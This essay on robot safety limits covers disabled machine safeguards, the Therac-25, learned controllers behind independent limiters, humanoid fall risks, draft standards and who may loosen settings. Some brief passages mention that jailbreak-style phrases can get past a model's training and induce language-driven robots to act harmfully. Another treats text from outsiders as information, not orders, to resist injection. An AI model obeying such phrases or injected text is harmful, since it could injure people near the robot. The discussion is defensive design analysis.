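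The newer survey links disabled safeguards to the same tasks as the death records. Asked when people most often disable safeguards, 63% of participants named finding and clearing faults, 52% setting up, and 51% repairs. About 45% said that people often or constantly disable movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices like light curtains and safety mats, which get in the way less.

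People might disable safeguards on collaborative arms more or less often than on these machines. An arm that is allowed to touch people needs no door, so a worker can reach in to straighten a bracket without disabling anything. But a low speed limit slows every cycle, not only those in which something jams, and saving time is the reason people give most often. A manager can also raise the limit from a menu the manufacturer provided for that purpose, which may not feel like disabling a safeguard.

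Safeguards disabled for a special task often stay disabled afterwards. In the inspections for the 2006 report, more than two-thirds of them were still disabled during normal automatic running. A robot limit that a technician raises for a test on Friday could easily still be raised on Monday.

On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators rated the danger from the disabled safeguard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The researchers assume that the experts' rating is close to the truth. Their convincing explanation for the difference is that someone who has worked at an unguarded machine a thousand times without injury comes to believe it is harmless. This weakens the argument that workers should set their own limits because they know the risk. A worker who has spent two years beside a robot arm has learned a lot about frequent bumps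 but almost nothing about an accident that happens once in twenty years. About 5% of the operators did not know that the safeguard on their machine was disabled.

Managers usually knew that safeguards were being disabled, or could have known. Companies tolerated the practice in nearly 60% of the cases inspectors examined for the 2006 report, and in about 14% they expected it of their operators. In the newer survey, 51% of participants knew of at least one case in which a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard, and only 17% could rule it out.

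| Type of company (2020–2022 survey) | Machines with safeguards disabled | Companies with an accident caused by this |
|---|---|---|
| Managers had tolerated it at least once | 33% | 37% |
| Managers did not tolerate it | 23% | 18% |

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, concludes that managers are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to disable. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Managers who tolerate disabled safeguards may cause more accidents, but an accident may also prompt an investigation that reveals what managers already knew.

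The survey also supports the doubts about small firms. Participants from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated that people disable safeguards on 37% of their machines, compared with 23% at companies with 250 or more. Superiors at small firms were also more likely to know about it. A rule that lets deployers adjust a robot's limits will probably work worst in workshops that have no safety engineer.

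Manufacturers' own staff also disabled safeguards. In 21% of responses to the newer survey, they had done so at the customer's site, mostly while installing the machine or running it for the first time. In 19 of the 202 cases from the earlier inspections, a manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to do it.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate that disabled safeguards lead to roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, but doesn't show how the figure was calculated. It can only be a rough guess, because the accident statistics don't record whether a safeguard was disabled.

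### Protection that the manufacturer removes

Locking customers out of the settings would prevent much of this, but a manufacturer could still remove a protection itself. The best-documented example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

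The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. For the Therac-25, the company decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died. The Therac-20's software had one of the same faults, but its hardware had shut off the beam. The company eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

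The hospitals had bought a machine with less protection than the one before it. They had not loosened anything themselves, and their staff had no practical way of telling that the protection was reduced. One case can't show how often manufacturers do this, and Leveson and Turner studied this one because it went so badly wrong. But the case does show why giving the manufacturer sole control of a limit is not enough unless someone outside the company checks the design.

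A current lawsuit raises a similar question about humanoid robots. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued it in a federal court in California. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit.

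The allegations most relevant to loosening safety limits come from a weaker source, Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a personal blog post that summarizes the complaint. According to the post, Gruendel claims that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. He also claims that the company showed investors a detailed safety plan and later cut it back.

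Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. The press accounts date from the days around the filing, before any court had tested the evidence, so they show only what each side claimed.

If Gruendel is right, the company itself loosened the protection, without any customer changing a setting. A deployer that received a robot without the feature might never have known it had existed. If Figure is right, the case is an ordinary employment dispute. Either way, outsiders know about the argument only because a safety engineer lost his job and sued.

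## Whether a limit holds when a learned model moves the robot

The Therac-25's manufacturer removed hardware that would have caught the software's mistakes. Robot manufacturers face a similar choice when they use a learned controller, a model trained on data to direct the robot's movements, often from camera images and a spoken request. Nobody can list in advance every movement the model will produce, so engineers usually put a separate safety function between it and the motors.

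In this arrangement, the learned controller only proposes movements. It might choose a new target for the arm ten times a second, and ordinary control software turns each target into motor commands. The safety function runs on separate hardware and continually checks the arm's actual speed, force and position against stored limits. It also checks the arm's distance from people if it has a sensor for that. If the arm breaks a limit, the safety function stops it, whatever the model proposed. *Built for the Real World*, from the American company Agility Robotics, describes a design of this kind in Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Agility added a dedicated industrial computer to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision.

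Separating the safety limits from the model works only if the model cannot change the stored limits. If an integrator gives the model the safety password, perhaps so that it can tune the robot by itself, the limits are no longer a separate layer of protection.

### "Go faster"

Suppose a learned controller runs the arm at the bracket bench. The safety limit is 1 metre a second and the arm is moving at 0.4. The worker says "go faster", and the model commands 0.8. The safety function doesn't intervene, because 0.8 is under the limit. It would also allow that speed if the production manager had set it by editing the program.

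She says it again, and the model outputs a command of 1.3 metres a second. The ordinary control software should cap the command just below 1 metre a second, so that the arm keeps working at its top permitted speed. If the cap fails, the arm passes the limit and the safety function stops it. An arm braking at 5 metres per second squared from 1.05 metres a second takes about 0.2 seconds and 11 centimetres to stop, so it would still hit a hand 5 centimetres away at nearly 0.8 metres a second. The safety function can therefore keep the arm close to the speed limit someone chose, but the arm can still injure someone if that limit is too high.

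She might also mean that she wants a higher limit. The model should have no way to raise it, however she asks and whoever she says she is, but it can tell her who holds the password.

European law will soon support this design. The European Union regulation bans hazardous changes to settings. It also allows a significant change in operating conditions only when someone deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose, except when a machine is in automatic mode and the change creates no hazardous situation. If a microphone picked up "go faster" from a radio, or from one colleague teasing another, it would be hard to argue that anyone had deliberately used a control.

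### Why training is a weaker guarantee

A manufacturer could instead train the model to keep below 1 metre a second near people, or put that rule in the model's written instructions. Either method would help but would be less reliable than an independent limiter.

Suppose the model breaks its speed rule once in a million movements, which would be an excellent record. At 360 brackets an hour and one movement per bracket, that is once in about 2,800 hours. Engineers commonly build robot safety functions to performance level d of ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety controls. That level allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the model would fail at least 360 times as often. This comparison overstates the limiter's advantage slightly, because the standard's figure mainly concerns faulty components and assumes that someone set the right limit. But a manufacturer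 would also need millions of trials to show that its model was this good, and would have to repeat many of them after retraining it.

People can also trigger a model's failures deliberately. A phrase that gets past the model's training once may work again for anyone who learns it, and people have already induced language-driven robots to act harmfully. The limiter does not process language, so a phrase cannot override it.

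### Hot drinks, knives and children

A limiter has a different weakness because it measures the arm and almost nothing about the job. An arm carrying a mug of hot tea over a toddler at 0.3 metres a second may be within every limit, even though the tea could scald the child, because the controller has no setting for the tea's temperature.

When a robot holds a knife, its limiter monitors force when it should monitor pressure. A blade edge a tenth of a millimetre wide that touches one centimetre of the back of a hand has a contact area of 0.01 square centimetres. A push of 10 newtons produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre there, more than five times the current pressure limit for that part of the hand. The force limit on a UR3e is accurate only to within 25 newtons, so the arm could cut someone with a force too small for the limiter to detect reliably.

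Keeping a child away from the robot doesn't always keep the child safe. A scanner can stop the arm when someone comes near, but a child who pulls the tablecloth from the far side of the table can bring the tea down without going near the robot.

In a general-purpose robot, only the learned model can recognise tea, knives and children, so any limit that allows for them has to depend on the model. Engineers can still design the robot so that recognising a knife can trigger a lower limit but never a higher one. If the model fails to recognise the knife, however, the normal limit applies, which is not safe for a knife.

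Erikk Cass of iMerit argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance went wrong earlier in its decision-making. He wants developers to show that their robots learn from every failure and unexpected situation, and he estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. His point about collision avoidance is sound for the mug of tea but goes too far for the bracket arm, because people who work within reach of an arm will sometimes put a hand in its way however well the arm behaves.

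Google DeepMind tests this kind of judgement with the ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses dangerous scenarios based on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to test whether models and people agree on what a robot should do. With the best set of written rules, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

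A second version, from September 2025, includes videos of someone about to get hurt, and pictures in which the model must point only to objects that a rule, such as a weight limit, allows it to handle. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about a scene and plan the robot's task, recognised injury risks better than its general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, by 6% on written scenarios and 10% on video.

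These results show progress, but outscoring another model doesn't show how many hazards the better one still misses. The tests also measure whether a model recognizes hazards, not how the robot moves. A model can correctly answer that nobody should carry hot tea over a child, and the robot may still do it because the model didn't detect the child or because a second model chose the path. Google DeepMind developed both the test and the models it reports on, so it would help a good deal if an outside laboratory repeated the work on a real robot.

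### Whose instructions count

Developers of AI models already rank the people who give instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts the company's own fixed rules first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on Claude, then to users. Under the constitution, Claude should also scrutinize requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

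That last rule suits robots well, since slowing a robot by mistake usually does far less harm than speeding it up. The ranking suits them less well. Suppose the deployer has a standing instruction to deliver 400 brackets an hour, and a worker with her hand beside the gripper says "slower". The ranking puts the deployer's instruction first, although the worker is the one who could be hurt.

Bystanders are even worse off, because they have no rank at all. Treating text from outsiders as information rather than orders makes sense for a chat model, since otherwise any web page could take control of it. But if a cleaner shouts "stop" at a robot, it should stop, or do whatever is safest at that moment, without first checking whether she is entitled to ask.

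Robots also have trouble telling who is speaking. In a chat product, the developer's instructions arrive through a separate channel that users normally can't write to. In a workshop, the robot's microphone picks up the production manager, the worker, a visitor and the radio. Voice recognition could help separate them, but it would be another learned system that makes mistakes. The model also learns in training whose instructions take priority, so that ranking is no more dependable than the speed rule.

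The idea of a top level that nobody further down can override does carry over to robots, where that level can be a circuit instead of written text.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. A robot that gently opens the wrong person's locker breaks no speed or force limit, so a limiter would not stop it. He wants engineers to plan how a robot leaves each task when someone withdraws permission. To test this, he proposes withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the plan. He would also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the plan.

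### When a stop makes the robot fall

As a last resort, a safety function can cut the power to an arm bolted to a bench. The brakes then close, and the arm stays more or less where it is. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone nearby.

A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that weighs 70 kg, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, releases about 620 joules when it falls flat. Under the collision formula, a free chest may absorb 1.6 joules, so even a small share of the fall's energy would be far too much. If the robot topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres a second. It can hit anyone within about its own height, so stopping half a metre from a person would endanger them if the robot then lost its balance.

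The third generation of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop for protection. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed, which Agility says created new risks. Agility fixed this by moving the safety computer onto the robot, and it also added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power after someone presses the emergency stop until the robot can come to rest without falling over.

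European law requires an emergency stop to halt the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as kneeling. The European Union regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall in use, and requires designers to ensure that a lost network connection does not lead to a hazardous situation. If a humanoid fell over whenever it lost contact with a remote controller, its manufacturer would struggle to meet the second requirement anywhere people could get close.

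A controlled stop weakens the separation between the two layers. The safety function can stop the arm on the bench without the model, but a walking robot needs working balance control for the second or two it takes to sit or kneel. If the software that made the mistake also controls balance, the last-resort stop depends on that same software. A manufacturer can reduce this dependence with a separate, simpler controller for sitting down, or with a wider base. A wheeled robot avoids much of the problem if its base is heavy and stable without power.

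### A standard still in draft

No published ISO standard deals with this hazard in industry. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 covers a robot walking around a factory.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft out for consultation, so it still needed a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a European version under the same number.

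The ISO draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It is Part 1, which covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop Part 2, on integrating robots into particular jobs, separately, so questions about the tool, the load and the layout will take longer to answer.

Novanta says the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. That is sensible while designs are changing so quickly, but someone then has to test whether a given design achieves the outcome. The companies that build and supply these robots, including Agility, are well represented in the drafting.

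China is planning nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the industry ministry announced on 2 December that it would open the plans to comment for a week. The planned ethics standard would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, a consent rule that ISO's contact limits don't have. It is also meant for robots in homes, elder care and childcare, which ISO 25785-1 leaves out. These are plans to write standards, so there are no force or speed limits to compare yet.

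### What Agility has claimed and what it has shown

On 15 September 2026, without waiting for the standard, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it says can work near people without a fence. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect when people are near, then stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. It signals with lights and sounds when it is about to move. It can carry about 50 pounds (23 kg), up from 35 pounds in the previous model, so it could also drop a heavier load.

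The company calls this "cooperative safety": the robot works in the same space as people but at a safe distance. That is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting, and it depends on detecting every person in time. Agility Robotics says the detection runs on the robot, on an Nvidia computing platform. A learned model is therefore part of the safety function. If it fails to detect a worker crouching behind a pallet, even an independent safety computer will not keep the robot at a safe distance from that worker.

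*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes an additional layer from a separate company, FORT Robotics. It includes a handheld device that lets a person stop a robot, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. These systems could help detect the worker behind the pallet, since a wall camera may have a view the robot lacks.

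The design is described in much more detail than the evidence that it works. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner, but the scene comes from a promotional video. The video shows that the robot can react correctly once, but a safety case needs evidence of how often it doesn't. Before the launch, Agility said of cooperative safety, "we have solved it", in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, but Claims Journal's report on the launch gives no figures for missed detections, stopping distances or falls.

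Agility does have a record with earlier models, which had logged more than 65,000 hours at the time of the launch. Those robots worked behind barriers, so their hours are little evidence of how safely they would share a floor with people. Even 65,000 hours beside workers without an injury would not be conclusive. By a standard statistical rule, that record would still be compatible with a true rate of one injury in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 150 robots working 16 hours a day would average one injury about every nine days.

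Agility Robotics also announced in November 2025 that Digit had passed an OSHA-recognised field inspection, but the inspected robot was an earlier model too. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so customers don't yet have their own records of how it performs.

An outside examination is possible. Nvidia runs an inspection laboratory for AI safety in robots, and an American accreditation body has confirmed its competence and impartiality. But Nvidia also supplies the computer that runs Digit's detection, so a buyer might prefer a laboratory with no commercial interest in the robot. Agility itself argues for measuring how often safety models fail and for monitoring them after delivery. Publishing those measurements for Digit 5 would answer most of these doubts. Agility's word alone is not enough because it has a strong commercial interest in being believed, with about $300 million in orders and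 a stock market listing planned for this year.

### Who loosens the limit when the manufacturer sends an update

Monitoring a learned model after delivery is useful only if the manufacturer can correct the model, so these robots will receive regular updates. Any update could change how the robot behaves near people.

The European Union regulation imposes several duties that help to trace such changes. Manufacturers must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to run safely, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. A log of interventions, and of every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, must cover the five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving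 behaviour must also record data on the safety decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year.

An inspector could use records like these to find out whether somebody had changed a limit shortly before an injury, which the Ohio injury claims did not show. But the regulation provides for the log and the decision data only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives injured workers, works councils and insurers no right to see these records, though other laws might.

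The version log also covers only safety software, so an update that changes the learned controller but not the limits may not appear in the five-year list of versions. The broader duty to collect evidence of software changes should still cover it.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Cybersecurity matters here because someone who can send a false update to a thousand robots can do more damage than a manager with one password.

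Suppose a genuine update arrives overnight, and in the morning the bracket arm moves at 0.9 metres a second instead of 0.4. The safety limit is still 1 metre a second and the checksum is the same. The deployer may have pressed "install", but it could not have known what the retrained model would do, so the manufacturer has loosened the limit in practice. The risk assessment may have covered the extra speed, but probably not a new path past the worker's face. If the update only adds an option, as when Universal Robots let customers switch off the wrist-torque limit, the person who turns the option on loosens the limit, although the manufacturer made it possible.

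A manufacturer has normally planned its own update, so under the regulation the update would not count as a substantial modification. It would therefore not require a new conformity procedure on that ground, even if it raised the risk. The duty to correct or recall machines that no longer comply would still apply.

The legal manufacturer in the bracket job is the integrator, who may never have foreseen an update from the company that made the arm. If the update also makes a new safety scanner necessary, it could count as a substantial modification. Read literally, the law might then treat whoever installed the update as the new manufacturer, even if that was a deployer who pressed a button to install it.

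An integrator can prevent this by stating in its documents which updates it has assessed, and a deployer can refuse any update that comes without a plain account of how it changes the robot's movement. Refusing every update would be a mistake, since some close security holes that an outsider could use to reach the safety settings.

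## How to set a floor and who may adjust what lies above it

A manufacturer's update or a production manager can speed up a robot, but neither can remove the floor, which is the minimum protection for people nearby. The floor sets a maximum on force and speed. If it limits the force on a clamped hand to 140 newtons, a setting of 100 is above the floor because it is more protective, and a setting of 160 breaks it. Before anyone can choose such a number, they have to decide what the floor should prevent.

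### What a floor should prevent

One answer is to set the floor at lasting injury, so that no setting may let the robot injure anyone within reach in a way that doesn't heal. The bracket arm may bruise a forearm, but it may not crush a finger so badly that the finger stays stiff, or hit an eye, because a blow there can permanently damage sight.

Machine designers already separate injuries that heal from injuries that don't. DGUV's *Industrial robots* reproduces a chart from ISO 13849-1 that helps them decide how reliable a safety function has to be, based on whether the injury would normally heal, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the hazard. If workers face a hazard constantly and can hardly avoid it, the chart gives performance level c for an injury that heals and level e, the highest, for one that doesn't. The European Union regulation likewise requires the Commission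 to consider how reversible the harm is when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment.

The current contact limits are meant to be stricter than a floor against lasting injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO/TS 15066 allows no injuries, even slight ones. Those limits would still apply in everyday use, and the floor would restrict how far anyone could exceed them.

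Taken literally, the rule would ban every robot, since someone could always trip over one and break a hip. It can only cover contacts that a competent assessor could foresee. It must also allow for occasional failures of a safety function, so someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guideline figures for acceptable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between that level and the limit, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, so companies must keep adding precautions until the cost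 of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE (2025) does not intend to change the principles behind these figures.

The limits concern only death, so they don't cover a bruise or a crushed finger. No works council would agree to limits on injuries converted from them. If ten crushed fingers counted as one death, for example, the limit for workers would become 1 in 100 a year, and a factory with 100 people beside robot arms could crush a finger every year without exceeding it.

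Even for deaths, the limits are too loose to constrain robots. American records contain about 1.6 robot deaths a year. The average risk of death would exceed the workers' limit only if fewer than 1,600 people in the country worked near robots. HSE admits that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of what the limit allows.

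A manufacturer would also struggle to prove that a new robot meets such risk limits. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of death is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 person-years without a death, for example 10,000 three-person households each living with one of the robots for a year.

The public doesn't judge risks by averages alone. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that sell adventure activities to the young, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE uses the case to show that concern about a risk can outweigh the figures. A humanoid robot that maimed a child would probably provoke a similar reaction, even if the average risk were low.

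Probability is more useful for deciding how reliable a limiter must be. Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside the arm, the chance of a dangerous failure during that time is less than 1 in 500 a year. If one in a hundred of those failures caused a lasting injury, the yearly risk of such an injury would be below 1 in 50,000. People may disagree about whether that is low enough, but they would have a specific figure to judge.

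A floor could instead be a rule that nobody may change a setting, tool or task without a new assessment. This would apply to the heavier bracket and the longer gripper, which no force limit covers. But it would permit any outcome an assessor approves, and competent assessors can read the same specification and arrive at speeds that differ by a factor of four.

| Rule | Bruised forearm | Crushed finger | Blow to the eye |
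|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting injury | Allowed | Forbidden if the finger may not fully recover | Forbidden |
| Limits on the risk of death | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it could kill |
| No change without assessment | Allowed if an assessor accepts it | Allowed if an assessor accepts it | Allowed if an assessor accepts it |

Only the rule against lasting injury matches what most people would expect for all three injuries, so it is the best basis for a floor. The assessment rule works better as a condition for changing anything above the floor.

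### From a rule to a number

Regulators have faced a similar problem with chemicals in workplace air. They want to prevent illness, but an inspector can only measure how much of a substance people breathe in. HSE describes how British committees dealt with this in 2001. For some substances, scientists could find an exposure that caused no observed harm. They then lowered it by a safety factor to allow for poor data or differences between animals and people. For others, such as many causes of cancer, they could find no safe threshold, so the limit was the lowest level reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control.

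One committee judged the science and another weighed the health risks against the cost. Both included employers and employees as well as scientists, and the public could comment before a limit took effect. Britain merged the two kinds of limit in 2005, but the method would suit robots well because it separates the measurements from the value judgements and gives employees a say in both.

Researchers have measured how much blunt pressure on an adult's hand causes pain, but not how much causes lasting injury. A committee using this method would start with the pain data and have little reason to allow much more than 140 newtons until more measurements are available. For eyes and for children, where no threshold exists, it would have to rule out contact or require designers to reduce it as far as they can.

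A limit of 140 newtons is still not a usable floor by itself. Applied through 0.2 square centimetres of bracket edge, that force produces more than three times the current pressure limit for the back of the hand. It is more than twice the force limit for the chewing muscle, but half of what the specification allows for a brief knock to a free hand. Its effect on a two-year-old's wrist is unknown.

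A floor therefore has to state whom it protects, what kind of contact it covers and what touches the person. For example, a floor might read: "When a blunt tool clamps the hand of a healthy working adult over at least 2 square centimetres, the force may not exceed 140 newtons." If the force is spread evenly, the pressure is at most 70 newtons per square centimetre, which meets the stricter palm limit from Magdeburg. This floor no longer applies if the tool has a sharp edge or a child can reach it, and the robot then needs a different floor or has to avoid contact.

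### Loosening under conditions

Technicians can't do some jobs with every protection switched on. To teach an arm a new pick-up point, for example, someone may have to stand beside it and watch the gripper close from a few centimetres away, where a laser scanner would normally keep the arm still. Point 1.2.5 of Annex III to the European Union regulation deals with such operations. A machine may run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled if selecting that mode meets four conditions at once:

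- It disables all other modes, so nobody can start the production program from another panel.
- Hazardous movement requires a control that the technician keeps holding. The arm stops when they let go.
- Hazardous movement is possible only at reduced risk, for instance at low speed, and linked equipment such as a conveyor must not create new dangers.
- Nothing that happens at the machine's sensors can start a hazardous movement. If a dropped bracket breaks the light beam that normally calls for the next pick, the arm stays where it is.

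The emergency stop must keep working, and the technician must be able to control the parts they are working on from where they stand. If a machine can't meet all four conditions together, the mode must switch on other protective measures that create a safe area for the work. The regulation does not name those measures, so designers have considerable freedom to choose them.

This is a better model for loosening limits than a password, because the person holding the control is beside the arm and can stop it by letting go, while someone with a password may be in an office. Unless someone tampers with the selector, the machine also can't go back into production with the protection still off. That happened with most of the disabled safeguards in the German inspections.

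Point 1.2.5 covers particular operations, such as setting up and clearing faults. It doesn't help a manager who wants more brackets an hour, because it requires someone to hold down a button, which nobody can do all day. A looser limit in production must instead satisfy the ban on hazardous changes to settings.

ISO 10218 applies the same idea to programming a robot by hand. DGUV describes the previous edition's rules, which allow the guards to be open in manual reduced-speed mode but limit the point where the tool attaches to 250 millimetres a second. The programmer holds down a movement key and a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the programmer lets go or clenches their hand in fright.

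By the collision formula, a 15 kg arm moving at 250 millimetres a second would hit a free hand with about 50 newtons and a trapped one with about 265, nearly twice the limit for sustained pressing. The familiar speed of 250 millimetres a second is therefore not safe in every situation. DGUV calls for a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear something, and the enabling switch has to provide the remaining protection.

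The previous edition also had a manual high-speed mode for testing a program at full speed. The programmer had to select high speed separately and stand in a protected position, with at least half a metre between the robot and the fence. If nobody pressed the enabling switch for more than five minutes, the selection expired and the programmer had to make it again. The timer was not a safety function, so nobody should have relied on it to prevent injury. Even so, a similar expiry would be worth adding to other settings, since many unsafe settings persist only because people forget them.

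The 2025 edition keeps both modes. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the selector should lock in each position, or something such as an access code can replace it. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed among the mandatory safety functions, with performance level d as the default. The older edition let manufacturers rely on the enabling switch instead of monitoring speed if their risk assessment supported this. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at an automation supplier, says that all but the weakest class of robots now need safe speed monitoring in reduced-speed mode.

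The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new edition of ISO 10218 to the list of standards that give a presumption of compliance with the old machinery directive, but it also repeals that list on 20 January 2027. The standard will need a new listing to have the same effect under the new regulation.

### Who may change what

This section uses two robots as examples. The bracket arm works beside trained adults, and a humanoid, 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kg, tidies a home where a two-year-old lives. The two tables below are this reference's own synthesis and do not appear in any law or standard.

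| Change | Factory arm beside trained adults | Humanoid in a home with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing contact with the eyes or throat | Nobody | Nobody; the same goes for any part of the child's head |
| Allowing contact with a sharp or hot load | Nobody | Nobody |
| Letting the robot restart by itself after a stop with someone in reach | Nobody | Nobody |
| Raising the clamping force | Deployer, up to 140 N on a hand with a blunt tool | Nobody |
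| Raising the speed limit near people | Deployer, within the floor | Nobody |
| Adding a tool, load or task | Deployer, after a new assessment | Manufacturer, after testing it for homes with children |
| Raising the working speed under the limit | User, within a set range | Adult user, within a range that is safe for the child |
| Making the robot slower, or keeping it further away | Anyone within reach | Anyone within reach, including the child |

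| Who may loosen it | Record kept | When it expires | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The floor, with the people, contact and tool it covers, and every update to the limiter | Never; a committee may revise it when better injury data appear | Nobody needs to, because the setting never gets looser |
| Deployer, after measurement and sign-off | Old and new values, tool, load, layout, test results, the reason, and who measured and signed | After a year, or at once if the tool, load, path, layout or control software changes | Any worker at the robot, a safety representative, the integrator or an inspector |
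| User, within a range | The value, the time and who chose it | At the end of the shift, or of the task in a home | Anyone within reach |

The production manager who wants a faster bracket arm now has to ask for a particular change, such as raising the speed limit from 0.25 to 0.5 metres a second along the first 50 centimetres of the path, where the arm can't trap anyone or reach a face. A technician measures the contacts at the new limit. Someone who gains nothing from the extra output, perhaps a safety engineer from another department or the insurer, then signs the result. The worker at the bench can read the record, and the new checksum goes beside the old one.

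If the manager later fits a steel gripper, the permission ends and the limit returns to 0.25. The controller can enforce the yearly expiry, but it may not detect a new gripper and can't detect that somebody has pushed the bench closer. A gripper that identifies itself electronically would solve the first problem, but the business would still depend on people knowing that moving a bench can cancel a permission.

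The worker can adjust the arm's working speed during her shift. When she goes home, it returns to the default, so the night worker doesn't start with a speed her colleague chose. The night worker can also cancel the deployer's higher limit, but restoring it takes someone with authority and a sign-off that is still valid. An employer might fairly object that one cautious worker could slow the whole line. If that keeps happening, the employer should find out what is worrying her.

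Reversing a loosened limit should lower the robot's speed promptly, but it shouldn't cut off a movement that someone depends on. Gill-Lakhowal wants a record of what authority existed throughout each action, which would show whether a permission had expired before a robot arm hit someone.

The home has no deployer in the usual sense. Parents don't own force gauges, and they gain from a faster robot while the child bears much of the risk. Almost every limit that a factory could loosen after measurement therefore stays fixed or can be changed only by the manufacturer. The parents can still choose when the robot works, which rooms it enters and how fast it moves within the child-safe range.

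A faster setting is defensible only where the child can't get in, such as a utility room with a door switch that slows the robot when the door opens. An adult would select it for one task, and it would lapse when the task ended. The adults might reasonably want more speed while the child is at nursery, but she may come home early, and a camera's failure to recognise her doesn't justify a higher limit.

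Force and speed settings don't stop the humanoid from falling on the child. Even a smaller machine of 30 kg, with its centre of mass 60 cm above the ground, would release about 180 joules if it fell. That is more than a hundred times the collision formula's limit for an adult's chest. If the safety floor is meant to prevent lasting injury, neither robot should share a room with a toddler until its manufacturer has shown that it can lose power or balance without falling on someone.

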